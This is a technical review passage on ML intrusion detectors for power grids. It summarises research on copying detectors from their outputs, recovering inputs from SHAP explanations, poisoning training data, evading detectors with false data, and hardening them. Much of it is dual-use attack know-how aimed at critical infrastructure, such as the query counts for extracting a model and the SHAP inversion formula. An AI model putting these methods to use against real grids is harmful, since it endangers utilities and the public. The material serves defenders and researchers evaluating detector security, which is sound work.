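Model extraction means building a working copy of a model from its outputs or explanations. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (Oliynyk, 2025) describes the usual version, in which the attacker submits inputs to the model, records its outputs, and trains the copy on the pairs. The attacker can then measure fidelity, the share of new inputs on which the copy and the original agree. If fidelity is too low, the attacker sends more queries, preferably ones close to the boundary between "alert" and "no alert", where the copy is most likely to be wrong.

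An attacker's copy of a detector is called a surrogate model. The attacker can test attacks on it without setting off any alarms, and an attack that fools the copy will often fool the original too.

Some simple models can be copied with algebra alone. A logistic model, a common type of classifier, computes the probability p of an attack from d features:

log(p / (1 − p)) = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d + b

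If the model returns p exactly, the attacker can calculate the left side, and each query gives one linear equation in the unknown weights w₁ to w_d and the constant b. There are d + 1 unknowns, so d + 1 suitably chosen queries are enough to solve for them. A logistic detector with six features would need seven queries.

Tramèr and colleagues introduced this attack, along with one for decision trees, in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), and tested their methods on two commercial services, BigML and Amazon. They found that models could still be copied, though less effectively, when a service returned only the predicted class. That is a reason to rate logs with exact scores as more useful to an attacker than logs that record only whether the detector raised an alert.

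Small tabular models are good targets for extraction because they have few inputs and fairly simple decision boundaries. *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (2022) is a survey that lists substitute-model attacks on logistic models, decision trees, random forests and neural networks, across data types including tabular and sequential data. Detectors that take time series as input are probably harder to copy because each input is a whole window of readings, and in a network with memory, the output can also depend on earlier inputs.

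How an attacker queries the detector matters more than the number of queries. Running 1,000 queries might take seconds on a purchased copy. It would take nearly 17 hours against a live detector that gives one verdict a minute, and every alert would be a chance to catch the attacker.

There is little direct evidence about extraction from grid detectors. *FlowGuard* (2026) presents a defence against model stealing for intrusion detectors in energy systems, but evaluates it on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. A defence that recognises suspicious queries to an image classifier may miss them when the queries are network traffic.

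### Recovering the data

An attacker may want the detector's training data more than the detector itself. In membership inference, the attacker tries to find out whether a particular record was in that data. The attacker trains several "shadow" models that imitate the target, some with the record and some without, then checks which group the target's response to the record more closely resembles. An autoencoder, for example, may rebuild a signal a little more accurately if it was trained on that signal.

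These differences can be small, and *Privacy Risks in Time Series Forecasting* (2025) notes that many such attacks fail when a model responds too similarly to records it was trained on and records it wasn't. Researchers are nevertheless extending the method to more kinds of time-series model. *Uncovering Memorization in Timeseries Imputation models* (2026), for example, applies it to models that fill gaps in data.

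Membership inference is usually the least useful of these methods to someone attacking a grid. Learning that the training data included last Tuesday's voltage readings doesn't help much if the attacker already has the readings. Learning that the company trained its detector on a recording of a particular attack would be more useful, since the detector would then probably recognise that attack. The method matters more for privacy, such as when the training data include household meter readings.

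Model inversion goes further and reconstructs the data. The attacker sends the model their own inputs, learns how inputs relate to outputs or explanations, and works backwards from someone else's output. The result may be a training record or an input that someone recently gave the model. The risk to recent inputs is easy to overlook because the model need not have memorised them.

SHAP, a popular explanation method, shows why. It gives each feature a number for how much that feature raised or lowered the model's output. For a linear model with independent features, the number for feature i is

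φᵢ = wᵢ(xᵢ − average of xᵢ)

Anyone who knows the weight and the average can solve this for xᵢ. If the weight on a voltage reading is 4, the average is 1.00 and the SHAP value is 0.08, then the reading was 1.02. An alert report that includes the SHAP values may therefore disclose the raw measurements even if it leaves them out. Oksuz and colleagues report that Toma and Kikuchi recovered inputs exactly from linear models, and that Luo and colleagues recovered them approximately from more complicated models, including on commercial platforms.

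The model file can reveal even more. In *Trained Random Forests Completely Reveal your Dataset* (2024), Ferry, Fukasawa and colleagues reconstructed training data from random forests, models in which many decision trees vote on the answer. They could recover all of the data if each tree had trained on the full dataset, even with only a few trees, and most of it if each tree had trained on a random sample, as is common. Random forests are popular for small tabular problems, and several of the Karlsruhe detectors use them. A company with such a detector should protect the model file as carefully as the training data.

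An attacker who has extracted a model can also use the copy for membership inference and inversion attacks, according to *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

### What explanations give away

Some types of explanation help an attacker much more than others. Gradients, which measure how the output changes when each input changes slightly, reveal the most. The gradient of a linear model is simply its list of weights, so a single query exposes them all. *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) proved that gradients also make small neural networks much easier to copy. In one of the paper's experiments on images of handwritten digits, a copy needed 10 gradient queries to reach 95% accuracy, compared with 1,000 queries that returned only labels.

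Counterfactual explanations are an even worse fit for security. A counterfactual is a similar input that would have received a different answer. It might give a rejected loan applicant useful advice about income, but for an intrusion detector it describes how the attack could have gone unnoticed. Counterfactuals also sit close to the model's decision boundary, which is where someone copying the model most needs information. In a test on census data by Aïvodji and colleagues, a copy agreed with the original about 93% of the time after 1,000 queries. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (Khouna and colleagues, 2025) later showed that the best possible counterfactuals let an attacker copy decision trees and tree ensembles efficiently, and often copy a tree exactly.

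However, the explanations grid operators are most likely to see are feature rankings from SHAP or a similar method called LIME. The newest evidence is more reassuring about the rankings themselves. An earlier attack called Autolycus, which Oksuz helped develop, uses these rankings to choose what to vary in the next query. It copied some small tabular models well, but its success did not show whether the rankings had helped.

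*CUTPURSE* (Magara, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested parts of the attack separately, on six tabular datasets and five types of model. Fidelity was on average 0.16 percentage points lower with SHAP's feature rankings than with randomly chosen features, a difference well within the range of chance. LIME's rankings didn't help on average either.

The bin edges in LIME's explanations did help. LIME sorts each continuous feature into bins, and using the edges of those bins to choose new queries raised fidelity by about 7 points on average and by up to 41. However, LIME's default edges are quartiles of the data that its user gives it. They depend on the data and not the model, so an attacker with similar data can calculate edges that work about as well. On a dataset about crops, one example per class was enough to do this for some models.

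Magara and colleagues then built an attack that uses no explanations. On datasets with continuous features, its fidelity was 7 points higher than that of Autolycus with full explanations. A company that hid LIME's bin edges but left the exact probabilities available would have gained very little protection.

None of the six datasets came from a power grid, and the researchers gave their attacker exact probabilities, the right type of model and data similar to the target's. When they limited the attacker to examples from 6 of 17 crops or 4 of 10 handwritten digits, the service's edges became about 5 points more useful than the attacker's. An attacker with no recordings from the target grid might be in a similar position. The new attack also did slightly worse than Autolycus on categorical data, so the findings probably apply better to detectors that read voltages and currents than to those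 that read protocols and command types.

### The Karlsruhe experiments

In a dissertation, Sánchez Collado tested explanations as a tool for attacking smart-grid models. Of the 34 earlier papers on attacks against such models that the dissertation reviews, only one used explanations, and it came from the same research group. The experiments support part of the dissertation's central hypothesis, which is that attackers will gain a new source of information if regulators require explanations.

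One experiment on evasion used a laboratory network that linked industrial controllers to simulated solar, wind and battery units through Modbus, an old protocol with no authentication. The data contained 39,704 normal records and 1,150 attack records, with six features each. Sánchez Collado trained two detectors, a random forest and a simpler linear model, and assumed that the attacker knew everything about them. The attacker altered the two most influential features, the address and length fields.

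For denial-of-service attacks, the linear model's detection rate fell from 94.8% to zero, and the random forest's fell from 94.8% to 1%. For attacks that modified data, the linear model's rate fell from 88.9% to zero, but the random forest's rose from 88.9% to 100%. The alterations covered up to 59% of the address field's range and 40% of the length field's, although the dissertation describes them as minimal. They were also changes to numbers in a table, and a real message with those values might not do what the attacker wanted, or might not work at all.

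In a follow-up, Sánchez Collado applied the same change to every possible pair of features. Changing the pair that SHAP ranked highest did the most damage. But six features form only 15 pairs, so an attacker who could test them freely would not have needed SHAP.

In other experiments, the attacker poisoned the training data by adding noise to chosen features, hoping that the model would label faults or attacks as normal. One target was a neural network that recognises disturbances in power quality, such as voltage spikes, from 640 features. Another was a random forest that looks for attacks in the digitised current and voltage measurements sent around a substation.

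| Target and choice of features | Features altered | Accuracy | Faults or attacks labelled normal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Power quality: no poisoning | 0 | 98.2% | 26 ± 5 |
| Power quality: random | 160 | 69.5% | 1,063 ± 743 |
| Power quality: SHAP | 160 | 79.7% | 1,056 ± 840 |
| Power quality: chosen by both SHAP and a second method | 43 | 97.1% | 276 ± 372 |
| Substation measurements: no poisoning | 0 | 99.5% | 81 |
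| Substation measurements: random | 8 | 99.4% | 97 ± 4 |
| Substation measurements: SHAP | 8 | 99.0% | 194 ± 6 |
| Substation measurements: the forest's built-in ranking | 8 | 99.0% | 197 ± 9 |

The dissertation emphasises the power-quality result with 43 features. The errors that the attacker wanted rose more than tenfold while overall accuracy fell by about one point, so the company might not have noticed the attack. But the spread between runs is larger than the average, and the dissertation doesn't compare the result with 43 features chosen at random. The attack may have been stealthy only because it altered fewer features. With 160 features, choosing them by SHAP produced about as many of the wanted errors as choosing them at random.

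The substation result is more convincing. Using the explanations roughly doubled the number of attacks that the detector labelled normal, with the same number of features altered. But the forest's built-in feature ranking worked as well as SHAP, and anyone with the model file can read that ranking without an explanation tool. The same method failed against a detector for a different substation protocol, which labelled no attacks as normal and lost less than two points of accuracy.

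Explanations also identified timestamps as the most important inputs to the substation-measurement detector. Sánchez Collado altered the timestamps to imitate the effect of false satellite time signals, which reduced accuracy from 99.5% to between 93.3% and 97.8%. The test changed 68,303 of 84,000 records, so it shows more about the importance of reliable clocks than about how much an attacker gains from explanations.

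The experiment with the most realistic outside attacker targeted a detector for S7, a protocol used by Siemens controllers. In this grey-box attack, the attacker could intercept traffic and knew how the detector built its features, perhaps from an insider, but did not have the model. The attacker inferred the detector's verdicts by watching whether staff responded to an incident, for instance by restarting a server. Sánchez Collado simulated this process, trained a surrogate model on the results, and used explanations of the surrogate to find out what the detector relied on. One of the most influential features was a byte pattern from a harmless request to read data.

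The attacker then repeated such requests while the company was collecting training data. A 1% increase reduced the detector's accuracy from 98.9% to 92.4%, and a 3% increase reduced it to 70.1%. For comparison, a detector that always answered "attack" would be right for about 62% of the original dataset. The dissertation doesn't report how closely the surrogate matched the detector, or how well the attack would have worked without explanations, so we can't tell how much of the damage the explanations caused.

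In all of these experiments, the attacker ran the explanation software on the real model or a copy, and never obtained an explanation that the company had produced for its operators or auditors. The results show that explanation methods can help an attacker who already has a model to explain, but not that requiring explanations makes a detector easier to defeat. They are better evidence for protecting training data, feature lists and model files, without which the attacks could not have started.

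The dissertation also describes how an insider could leak a model file by hiding its details in images of network traffic. Some detectors use these images as input, and companies may share them with each other as threat information. Two of the three hiding methods preserved the detector's accuracy, so its performance would not have exposed the insider.

### Whether operators and auditors should get explanations anyway

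Operators have good reason to want a detector to explain its alerts. When an intruder stopped the turbine at the smaller Polish heat plant, the company blamed its contractor's engineers. A risk score alone might not have changed anyone's mind, but an alert that pointed to unfamiliar connections to three controllers would have given the staff something to check. *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence Framework for Proactive Detection and Risk Explanation* (2023), which proposes a detector for smart grids, includes explainability in its requirements for a trustworthy system.

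The case for giving explanations to auditors is stronger still, as the S7 experiment illustrates. The detector had learned to rely on a harmless read request, a flaw that was not apparent from its 98.9% accuracy. An auditor with the same explanations as the attacker could have found the flaw first. Hiding the explanations would not have stopped the attacker from finding it, because the attacker generated their own.

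This doesn't justify giving everyone every kind of explanation. To judge an alert, an operator needs to know which device is involved, which readings or connections look wrong, and what normal would look like. Gradients and exact counterfactuals add little to this information and are much more useful for copying or evading the detector. An auditor may need them to look for hidden flaws, but can study them in a controlled setting, so the company doesn't need to attach them to every alert.

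Even a modest explanation needs protection after the operator has read it. Companies forward alert reports to contractors, suppliers and insurers, and a collection of reports could show an attacker what the detector relies on and what the grid was doing at the time. Oksuz and colleagues list this secondary disclosure separately from attacks that query the model, because limiting the number of requests, the usual defence against querying, doesn't prevent it.

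The attack studies measure only how much explanations help an attacker. A company also needs to know whether explanations help its operators judge alerts more accurately, which it could test by running the same drill with and without them.

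## Testing a detector against attacks designed to evade it

An ordinary accuracy test measures how well a detector recognises undisguised attacks. In an evasion test, the tester alters the attacks to make them look normal to the detector, then compares the detection rate (the share of attacks it catches) before and after. In the published experiments described here, the drop ranges from less than one percentage point to almost 90. Some detectors are harder to fool than others, but much of the variation comes from how researchers set up their tests.

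### Designing a fair test

Evasion results mean little unless the tester states what the attacker knows and can do. *Penetrating the Power Grid* (Mutua, Nadjm-Tehrani and Matoušek) uses a five-item checklist: whether the attacker can access the training data, knows the features, knows the model, gets feedback from the detector, and can change real traffic or only the detector's inputs. The last item is easy to overlook. Editing a table of features, as in the Karlsruhe evasion experiment, is easier than sending a real message or tampering with a meter, either of which may change several features at once.

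The altered readings should also be physically possible. Many early studies borrowed methods from image recognition, where a small change to a photograph succeeds if it fools the software and people don't notice it. Altered grid readings must also be consistent with one another. *Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems* (2026) concludes that applying the image methods directly doesn't work well on power systems, although researchers have since designed attacks that get past both the residual test and a learned detector.

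In *Evasive attacks against autoencoder-based cyberattack detection systems in power systems* (2024), Khaw, Abiri Jahromi and colleagues set out three conditions for a successful attack on a substation: the false message must reach the right device, get past the detector, and still have the physical effect the attacker wants, such as making a protective relay cut the current. They showed that an attacker with full access to an autoencoder could craft data that both evaded it and triggered the relay, but not when starting from naive data. A test that ignores these conditions may count an attack as successful when the residual test would have caught it, or make a detector look robust because the attacks were poorly designed.

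The test must also let the attacker adapt to the defence. *@PAD* (Ozdagli, Barreto and Koutsoukos, Vanderbilt University, 2020) retrained a neural network on attacks that had fooled an earlier version. The new network correctly classified about 80% of attacks designed for the old one, but only 39% of attacks designed for itself. Testing it only on the old attacks would have made the retraining look much more effective than it was.

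A more basic flaw is that training and test data are often too alike. Readings taken a moment apart are nearly identical, and one attack may fill hundreds of consecutive records. If researchers shuffle the records before dividing them, the test set will contain near-copies of records from the training set. *ICS Cybersecurity Datasets* (2026), a review of data from industrial control systems, describes this problem, called data leakage, as a recurring weakness. Training on earlier data and testing on later data helps, but the review notes that information can still leak if a window of readings spans both periods, or if researchers use the test data to scale the inputs or set the alarm threshold.

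*Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection* (2026) measured the effect on traffic from internet-connected devices. One detector appeared to catch 93.7% of attacks when the researchers split the data randomly, but only 79.7% when they kept each recording session entirely in the training set or the test set. When they gave it timestamps, it caught more than 99% with either split, because the time of a recording revealed whether it contained an attack. The Karlsruhe detector for substation measurements also relied most on timestamps, so its 99.5% accuracy may partly reflect when the researchers behind it staged their attacks.

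A fair test leaves some kinds of attack out of the training data. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) did this by splitting ordinary computer-network traffic by time. A random forest caught 99.5% of familiar attacks and scored 98.5% in the worst evasion test, but caught only about 70% of unfamiliar attacks. One neural network caught 96% of familiar attacks but only 18% of unfamiliar ones. Resistance to disguised versions of old attacks is therefore poor evidence that a detector will recognise new kinds of attack.

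### Three experiments on one small testbed

Mississippi State University and Oak Ridge National Laboratory built a miniature power system with two generators and four circuit breakers, then recorded normal operation, faults and staged attacks. Each record has 128 features, 116 of them electrical measurements. The Vanderbilt researchers used this data, and so did Mutua and colleagues. *Adversarial attacks on machine learning cybersecurity defences in Industrial Control Systems* (Anthi, Williams and colleagues, 2021) used it too.

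| Study | Detector | Attacker's knowledge | Measure | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthi and colleagues | Random forest and decision tree | Data and features, but not the model | Attacks caught | 54–56% | 27–34% |
| Mutua and colleagues | XGBoost, another tree-based model | Similar data and the features, but not the model | Accuracy | 94.6% | 70.9% |
| Mutua and colleagues | Random forest | Same | Accuracy | 84.7% | 64.2% |
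| Ozdagli and colleagues | Small neural network | Everything | Attacks caught | 91% | 26% |

Anthi and colleagues imagined the attacker as a chief network engineer with access to the data. Their headline result is that performance fell by 6 and 11 percentage points, measured by F1. This score combines precision P, the share of alerts that are real, with the detection rate R:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The reported F1 score is an average over normal and malicious records. Most of the test records were normal and the attacker didn't alter those, so the average greatly understates the drop in detection. The share of attacks caught fell by more than 20 percentage points, according to the underlying counts. However, some alterations made the attacks easier to detect.

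The detectors also performed poorly before anyone tried to evade them. They wrongly flagged about 40% of normal records. The random forest had an F1 of 0.94 in cross-validation (repeatedly training on most of the data and testing on the rest) but only 0.61 on the separate test set. The gap is odd because the researchers chose both sets at random from the same recordings, and the paper doesn't explain it.

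Mutua and colleagues gave the defender one part of the data and the attacker another, assuming that an insider could record similar traffic. The attacker trained surrogate models and tried the resulting attacks on the defender's detectors without querying them first. The researchers describe the attacks as realistic, but they used methods from image recognition and do not report checking the experiments' altered measurements against the physics of the grid.

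In both studies the attacker did considerable damage without access to the model, which suggests that secrecy alone is weak protection. But the attacker had a large sample of data from the same small system. An outsider with no data from the system would find it much harder to build a good surrogate.

The Vanderbilt attacker used one attack to hide another, disabling a sensor so that its reading registered as zero and the detector classed the other attack as normal. The detector caught 708 of 774 attacks with all readings present, but 202 when one well-chosen reading was removed. With six removed, the reported accuracy implies that it caught about 20.

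This detector was weak too. It flagged 113 of 220 normal events as attacks, and its accuracy of about 82% was barely better than the 78% it would have scored by labelling everything an attack. The attacker could also remove a different reading for each record. On a real grid, disabling a measuring device like the testbed's would probably remove all 29 of its readings at once, and staff might well investigate the silent device. The experiment is still a good reason to include missing readings in every test, since sensors also fail without an attack.

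### What the attacker gains from knowing the grid

The best way to measure how much a secret matters is to run the same attack with and without knowledge of it. Takiddin, Ismail and colleagues came fairly close to this in *Spatio-Temporal Graph-Based Generation and Detection of Adversarial False Data Injection Evasion Attacks* (2024). They simulated standard test grids with 14, 39 and 118 connection points, made ten layouts of each size, and tested the detectors on layouts that were not in the training data.

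The table gives detection rates for three of the detectors. The graph neural network learns how readings at connected points relate to one another. The graph autoencoder, which the researchers propose as the most robust design, also uses the order of readings over time.

| Attacker's knowledge | Simple neural network | Graph neural network | Graph autoencoder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary false data, no evasion | 76.0% | 94.1% | 97.5% |
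| Neither the detector nor the grid | 66.9% | 92.2% | 97.1% |
| The detector, but not the grid | 65.2% | 91.5% | 96.6% |
| Both, attacking random points | 57.2% | 89.3% | 95.6% |
| Both, attacking the most connected points | 51.4% | 87.8% | 95.4% |

Attackers who knew the detector lowered its detection rate by only 0.5 to 1.7 points. Those who also knew the grid's layout and data lowered it by a further 1 to 8 points, even when they chose targets at random. Both kinds of knowledge helped attackers most against the weakest detector. These results support protecting the grid's layout more carefully than the type of model, and they suggest that a company with a good detector risks less by letting an auditor inspect it.

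The exact figures are less reliable than the overall pattern. The averages appear to mix disguised attacks with ordinary ones, which would understate the effect of evasion. The attack formulas don't require the altered readings to satisfy the power-flow equations. The reported false-alarm rates also rise under attack, from 5.2% to 11.5% for the graph neural network. Altering only the malicious records should not change how a fixed detector classifies normal ones, so the detectors or their thresholds may have differed between tests.

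### Evasion without querying the live detector

*HKD-ACPA* (Ren, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a study dated 24 November, tested an attacker who couldn't submit trial attacks to a detector to learn its weaknesses but had obtained some of its past outputs.

The detector is meant to identify which transmission lines someone has physically attacked. The attacker disconnects or alters some lines in an area, blocks the readings from that area, and falsifies a few readings from just outside it. To prepare, the attacker trains a surrogate of the detector without seeing the detector's model. The attacker trains it on the local grid layout, the electrical properties of the lines, past measurements from the area, and past detector outputs intercepted on the communication network. Those outputs include the detector's confidence that each line was under attack.

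Ren and colleagues simulated two standard test grids, with 30 and 118 connection points, and used 1,000 test cases on each. The attacker could falsify up to nine readings, each by no more than 25%. In the "before" columns, the attacker has damaged lines and blocked readings but has not yet falsified any.

| Result | 30 points, before | 30 points, after | 118 points, before | 118 points, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
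| Attacked lines missed | 29.8% | 44.3% | 25.3% | 33.3% |
| Intact lines wrongly flagged | 5.2% | 49.6% | 30.0% | 42.0% |
| F1 | 0.77 | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.63 |

On the smaller grid, false alarms accounted for most of the decline in the detector's performance. The detector still found more than half of the attacked lines, but it also flagged half of the intact ones, which could send repair crews to the wrong places. A test that measured only missed attacks would have overlooked these false alarms.

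Random changes to readings were much less effective than the designed ones. When the detector had initially found every attacked line, random changes made it miss at least one about 25% of the time on each grid. The designed changes did so 74% of the time on the smaller grid and 46% on the larger one.

The attack also lowered F1 more than two methods that queried the live detector did, although those methods lowered it more on the smaller grid when the attacker could falsify 12 or 15 readings. Blocking queries is therefore not enough if past outputs leak. The confidence scores seem especially useful to an attacker. When the researchers used them to correct the surrogate, its squared error fell by about two-thirds, while its agreement with the detector's yes-or-no verdicts changed by less than five points. The researchers suggest encrypting the scores or making them less precise.

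Secrecy may still help, because the attack depends on information that a company can protect. The simulated records contain many attacks on the lines that the attacker wants to target, while a real utility's logs might contain none. A surrogate trained only on normal operation could perform much worse. The detector also had no separate check that the readings were physically consistent. Ren and colleagues recommend adding one, because it could expose some of the false readings.

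### A stricter evaluation across several testbeds

*Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids* (Hoque, Sharif and colleagues, November 2026) uses several datasets because few researchers have a single one that includes real network traffic, real electrical measurements and a known grid layout. It is the most careful of the studies described here about data leakage, and when evaluation methods give different results, it reports the less favourable one.

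The researchers began with recordings that pair network traffic with electrical measurements. These gave 1,529 half-second windows covering normal operation and five kinds of attack. They trained a random forest to distinguish these six classes, then changed only how they divided the data. The scores are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each class.

| Division of the data | Macro-F1 |
| --- | --- |
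| Random shuffle | 0.96 |
| Blocks of consecutive windows | 0.93 |
| Training on the past and testing on the next block, at eight points in time | 0.88 on average, from 0.77 to 0.97 |
| Training on the first 75% and testing on the last 25% | 0.80 |

Keeping neighbouring windows together lowered the score only slightly. Most of the drop came from drift, a change in conditions between the earlier and later data. Each recording lasted only minutes, so drift could be far greater for a detector that runs for a year.

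Hoque and colleagues repeated the comparison with four other types of model, and all of them did worse on later data. A neural network that reads five windows at a time dropped the most, from 0.99 to 0.87, although it had looked like the best model when the data was randomly shuffled. On the later data, the four more flexible models scored within 0.03 of one another, so a buyer comparing products would learn more from asking how the supplier divided the data than which model it used.

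Even the lower scores may be too high, because the original recordings captured each kind of attack in a separate session, and splitting the recordings by time doesn't fix this. The two most influential features, the number of packets and the total amount of data in a window, may reflect how busy the network was during a session rather than whether an attack was under way.

To test evasion, the researchers first altered the detector's inputs directly. They treat these results as worst cases, since a real grid might never produce such inputs. Macro-F1 fell from 0.96 to 0.79 with random changes and to 0.80 with an attack designed on a surrogate. It fell to 0.67 when the attacker could query the detector itself, and to 0.34 when the attacker could also change the network features. The surrogate attack was therefore no better than random changes, and querying the real detector made attacks more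 effective. In the study by Ren and colleagues, however, attacks designed on a good surrogate beat most of those that queried the detector. Blocking queries probably protects a company less when the attacker already has what they need to build a good surrogate.

The researchers then required every false reading to fit the physics of a simulated grid with 14 connection points. The detector did no better, with macro-F1 falling from 0.97 to 0.33. When some lines had no meters, it caught only 26% of the false data. However, the attacker was very well informed, since it knew the grid model and saw the detector's score for each attempt.

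An attacker who knows only part of the grid may be easier to catch than one who knows almost nothing. In the toy grid with three meters, suppose the attacker wrongly believes that the third meter reads x instead of 2x, and adds 0.6 to every reading. The residual is about 0.35, above the threshold of 0.24. With the correct model, the attacker would add 0.6, 0.6 and 1.2 and leave no residual. Hoque and colleagues found the same pattern on the 14-point grid, where attackers with partial knowledge made large changes that didn't fit together. Against the more realistic AC model, attacks designed with the simpler DC model stopped triggering the residual test only once the attacker's knowledge of the topology reached some level between half and all of it.

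This is encouraging for a company that keeps its topology secret, but in another November study, an attack built with limited knowledge of the system usually evaded detection. *Stealthy, High-Impact False Data Injection Attacks in Smart Grid Using Physics-Constrained GAN* (2026) trained a neural network to generate physically plausible false data. Across four scenarios, the attack evaded ten learned detectors 78% to 89% of the time on average. Even against the strongest detector, which checks physical consistency, it succeeded 74% of the time. It also passed a chi-squared residual test in 82% to 88% of cases. A rival attack passed that residual test 96% of the time in one scenario but evaded the learned detectors only 12% of the time, so testers need to report results for the two kinds of check separately.

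Attackers can also try to evade detectors that look for sudden changes by making their changes gradually. Hoque and colleagues tested this on grids with 14 and 118 connection points, with each detector set to a false-alarm rate of about 5%. A detector of sudden changes caught every attack that shifted a voltage angle by 0.1 degrees or more per time step. At 0.02 degrees per step, it caught 10% of attacks on the smaller grid and 14% on the larger one. A second detector, which learned which combinations of voltages and angles normally occur together, caught all of the slowest attacks on the smaller grid but only 48% on the larger one. It has not been tested against a fully adaptive attacker who coordinates changes at many points to imitate a normal combination.

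The most worrying result came from attacks that weren't designed to evade detection. The researchers tested a network detector on real traffic in IEC 104, a protocol that control centres use to communicate with substations. With a false-alarm rate of 2.4%, it caught 98% of attacks that blocked reports and 87% of those that replayed old messages, but only 11% of those that changed the values inside messages. The detector read message headers, which don't contain those values. Keeping the detector secret doesn't help here, because an attacker can get past it without knowing it exists.

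### Why most alerts may be false

A detector can have excellent test results and still waste most of its users' time. Suppose it judges 1,000,000 time windows a day, of which 10 are malicious. It catches 99% of malicious windows and wrongly flags 0.1% of normal ones. On an average day it produces 9.9 real alerts and about 1,000 false ones. If p is the share of windows that are malicious, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of alerts that are real is

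dp / (dp + f(1 − p)) = 9.9 / 1,009.9 ≈ 1%

If each alert took five minutes to check, the company would need more than 80 hours of staff time a day. Detecting every attack would barely change this. For half the alerts to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.001%, or one normal window in 100,000.

On a test set with equal numbers of malicious and normal windows, 99.9% of the same detector's alerts would be real. Mutua and colleagues used such balanced data, and half of the test samples in the study by Takiddin and colleagues were normal. Balanced data can still give a sound estimate of the miss rate and the false-alarm rate, but precision, accuracy and F1 all depend on how common attacks are. A supplier should report the miss rate and the false-alarm rate separately so that the buyer can calculate what share of alerts would be real on its own grid.

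The buyer also needs to know how often the detector produces a result. Hoque and colleagues tested a network detector that classified one two-minute window at a time, so a false-alarm rate of 2.4% meant about six false alarms per eight-hour shift. They warn that even six per shift could cause alarm fatigue. At a million windows a day, the same rate would produce 24,000 false alarms daily.

Counting windows can make a detector look worse than it is. All 10 malicious windows might belong to one attack, and a single alert might be enough to expose it. Software can also group repeated alerts about the same device. But an attacker who has found a reliable way to evade the detector may get every window past it, so testers should not treat the 10 windows as 10 independent chances to catch the attack. Along with the rates per window, they should report how many whole attacks the detector caught and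 how many alerts remained after grouping.

### From test grids to a working utility

Utilities rarely share operating data, for legal and security reasons, so researchers rely on simulations and small laboratories, and many papers reuse the same few systems. The agreement between the three studies on the Mississippi State testbed is weaker evidence than it looks, because any quirk in that data could have affected all of them.

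Results can change a lot even between test grids. With the same limit of nine false readings, the attack by Ren and colleagues was much less effective on the grid with 118 connection points than on the one with 30. The better of the two detectors that Hoque and colleagues tested against slow attacks also did worse on a larger grid. A utility's grid can have thousands of connection points, a layout that changes during maintenance, and equipment of many ages. Percentages measured on a test grid may not apply to such a system, whether they describe an attack or a defence.

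Some findings should carry over to other grids because they don't depend on a grid's details. Header data can't reveal a false value that appears only in the body of a message. Where neighbouring readings are similar, random shuffling puts near-copies of training readings in the test set. When attacks are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can make most alarms false. Adaptive attacks will probably also outperform fixed ones on other grids, and knowing the grid will probably help an attacker. These last two findings are less certain to carry over, but both have a clear explanation.

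Laboratory results probably underestimate false alarms, because real networks have maintenance work, failed sensors and new equipment, which can trigger alarms in a model trained on tidy data. The results probably also overestimate how easily an outsider could evade a detector. Most of the experiments give the attacker accurate data, precise control of the readings and plenty of opportunity to prepare, with no other security system in place. However, the intruders in Ukraine and Poland got far enough inside to suggest that a patient attacker could collect some of the necessary data.

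A utility can measure a detector's false-alarm rate by running it on the utility's own live data for several months without acting on the alerts. That period should include maintenance and, ideally, more than one season. The miss rate is harder to measure because real attacks are rare and staging them on a live grid would be dangerous. The utility can instead stage attacks on spare equipment, or add simulated ones to a copy of its recorded data, using its actual grid layout and letting the testers adapt their attacks to the detector. The resulting estimate would cover only the attacks the testers thought of, and a real attacker may think of others.

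## Hardening a detector and its training pipeline

A company that finds weaknesses in its detector can retrain it, add other checks around it, or keep changing what an attacker needs to know. Published tests of these defences often show large gains, but in several of them the attacker didn't know the defence was there. A defence that works only when attackers don't know about it stops working once an insider leaks the design, and it is awkward to show to an auditor.

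Some defences don't need to keep anything secret. Others depend on a secret that the company can replace after a leak, such as a cryptographic key or a random setting. Defences that depend on a fixed secret, such as the layout of the grid, are the weakest because the company can't change the secret once it leaks.

### Adversarial training

In adversarial training, engineers create disguised attacks, add them to the training data with correct labels, and retrain the model. The retrained model should resist these attacks even if the attacker knows how the engineers trained it.

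Madabhushi and Dewri tested adversarial training on detectors that monitor household electricity use in *Mitigating Over-Generalization in Anomalous Power Consumption Detection using Adversarial Training*. The detectors predict each minute's consumption from the previous hour's and raise an alarm if the prediction is too far off. The assumed attacker hijacks many air conditioners, water heaters and car chargers and switches them on together to destabilise the grid. When an attack caused a 12 kW surge lasting three hours, the simplest detector's predictions soon rose to match, so the detector raised no alarm.

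To prevent this, the researchers altered the most recent reading in 5% of the training examples but left the correct prediction unchanged. The table shows results for the attacks the original detectors handled worst, which were small surges in more than 70% of readings.

| Model | Attacks caught, before | Attacks caught, after | False alarms, before | False alarms, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
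| Simple neural network | 28% | 89% | 85% | 3% |
| Network with memory | 50% | 94% | 52% | 5% |
| Larger network with memory | 61% | 63% | 36% | 41% |

These figures come from the simplest of the three methods the researchers used to generate altered readings. With a more elaborate method, the middle model caught only 69% of attacks and had a false-alarm rate of 50%. Engineers therefore have to test each combination of model and training method.

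The 3% false-alarm rate is probably too optimistic, and the paper's summary gives it as 30%. The researchers set the simple model's threshold at the 80th percentile of its scores on validation data, which suggests about one ordinary minute in five would trigger an alarm. The rate may look lower in the test because the detector divides each error by the average of its past errors, and a recording full of attacks raises that average.

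The Vanderbilt researchers designed new attacks against their retrained network, which handled them far worse than the old ones. Madabhushi and Dewri did not design new attacks against their retrained models. Adversarial training is worth doing because it is fairly cheap and the company can disclose it, but a supplier's claim about it means little unless the retrained model has been tested against new attacks designed for it.

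### Physical checks and combined detectors

A physical consistency check tests whether all the readings could be true at once. The standard example, the residual test, fails against an attacker who knows the matrix H and controls enough meters. The company can protect some of the meters even if it can't keep H secret.

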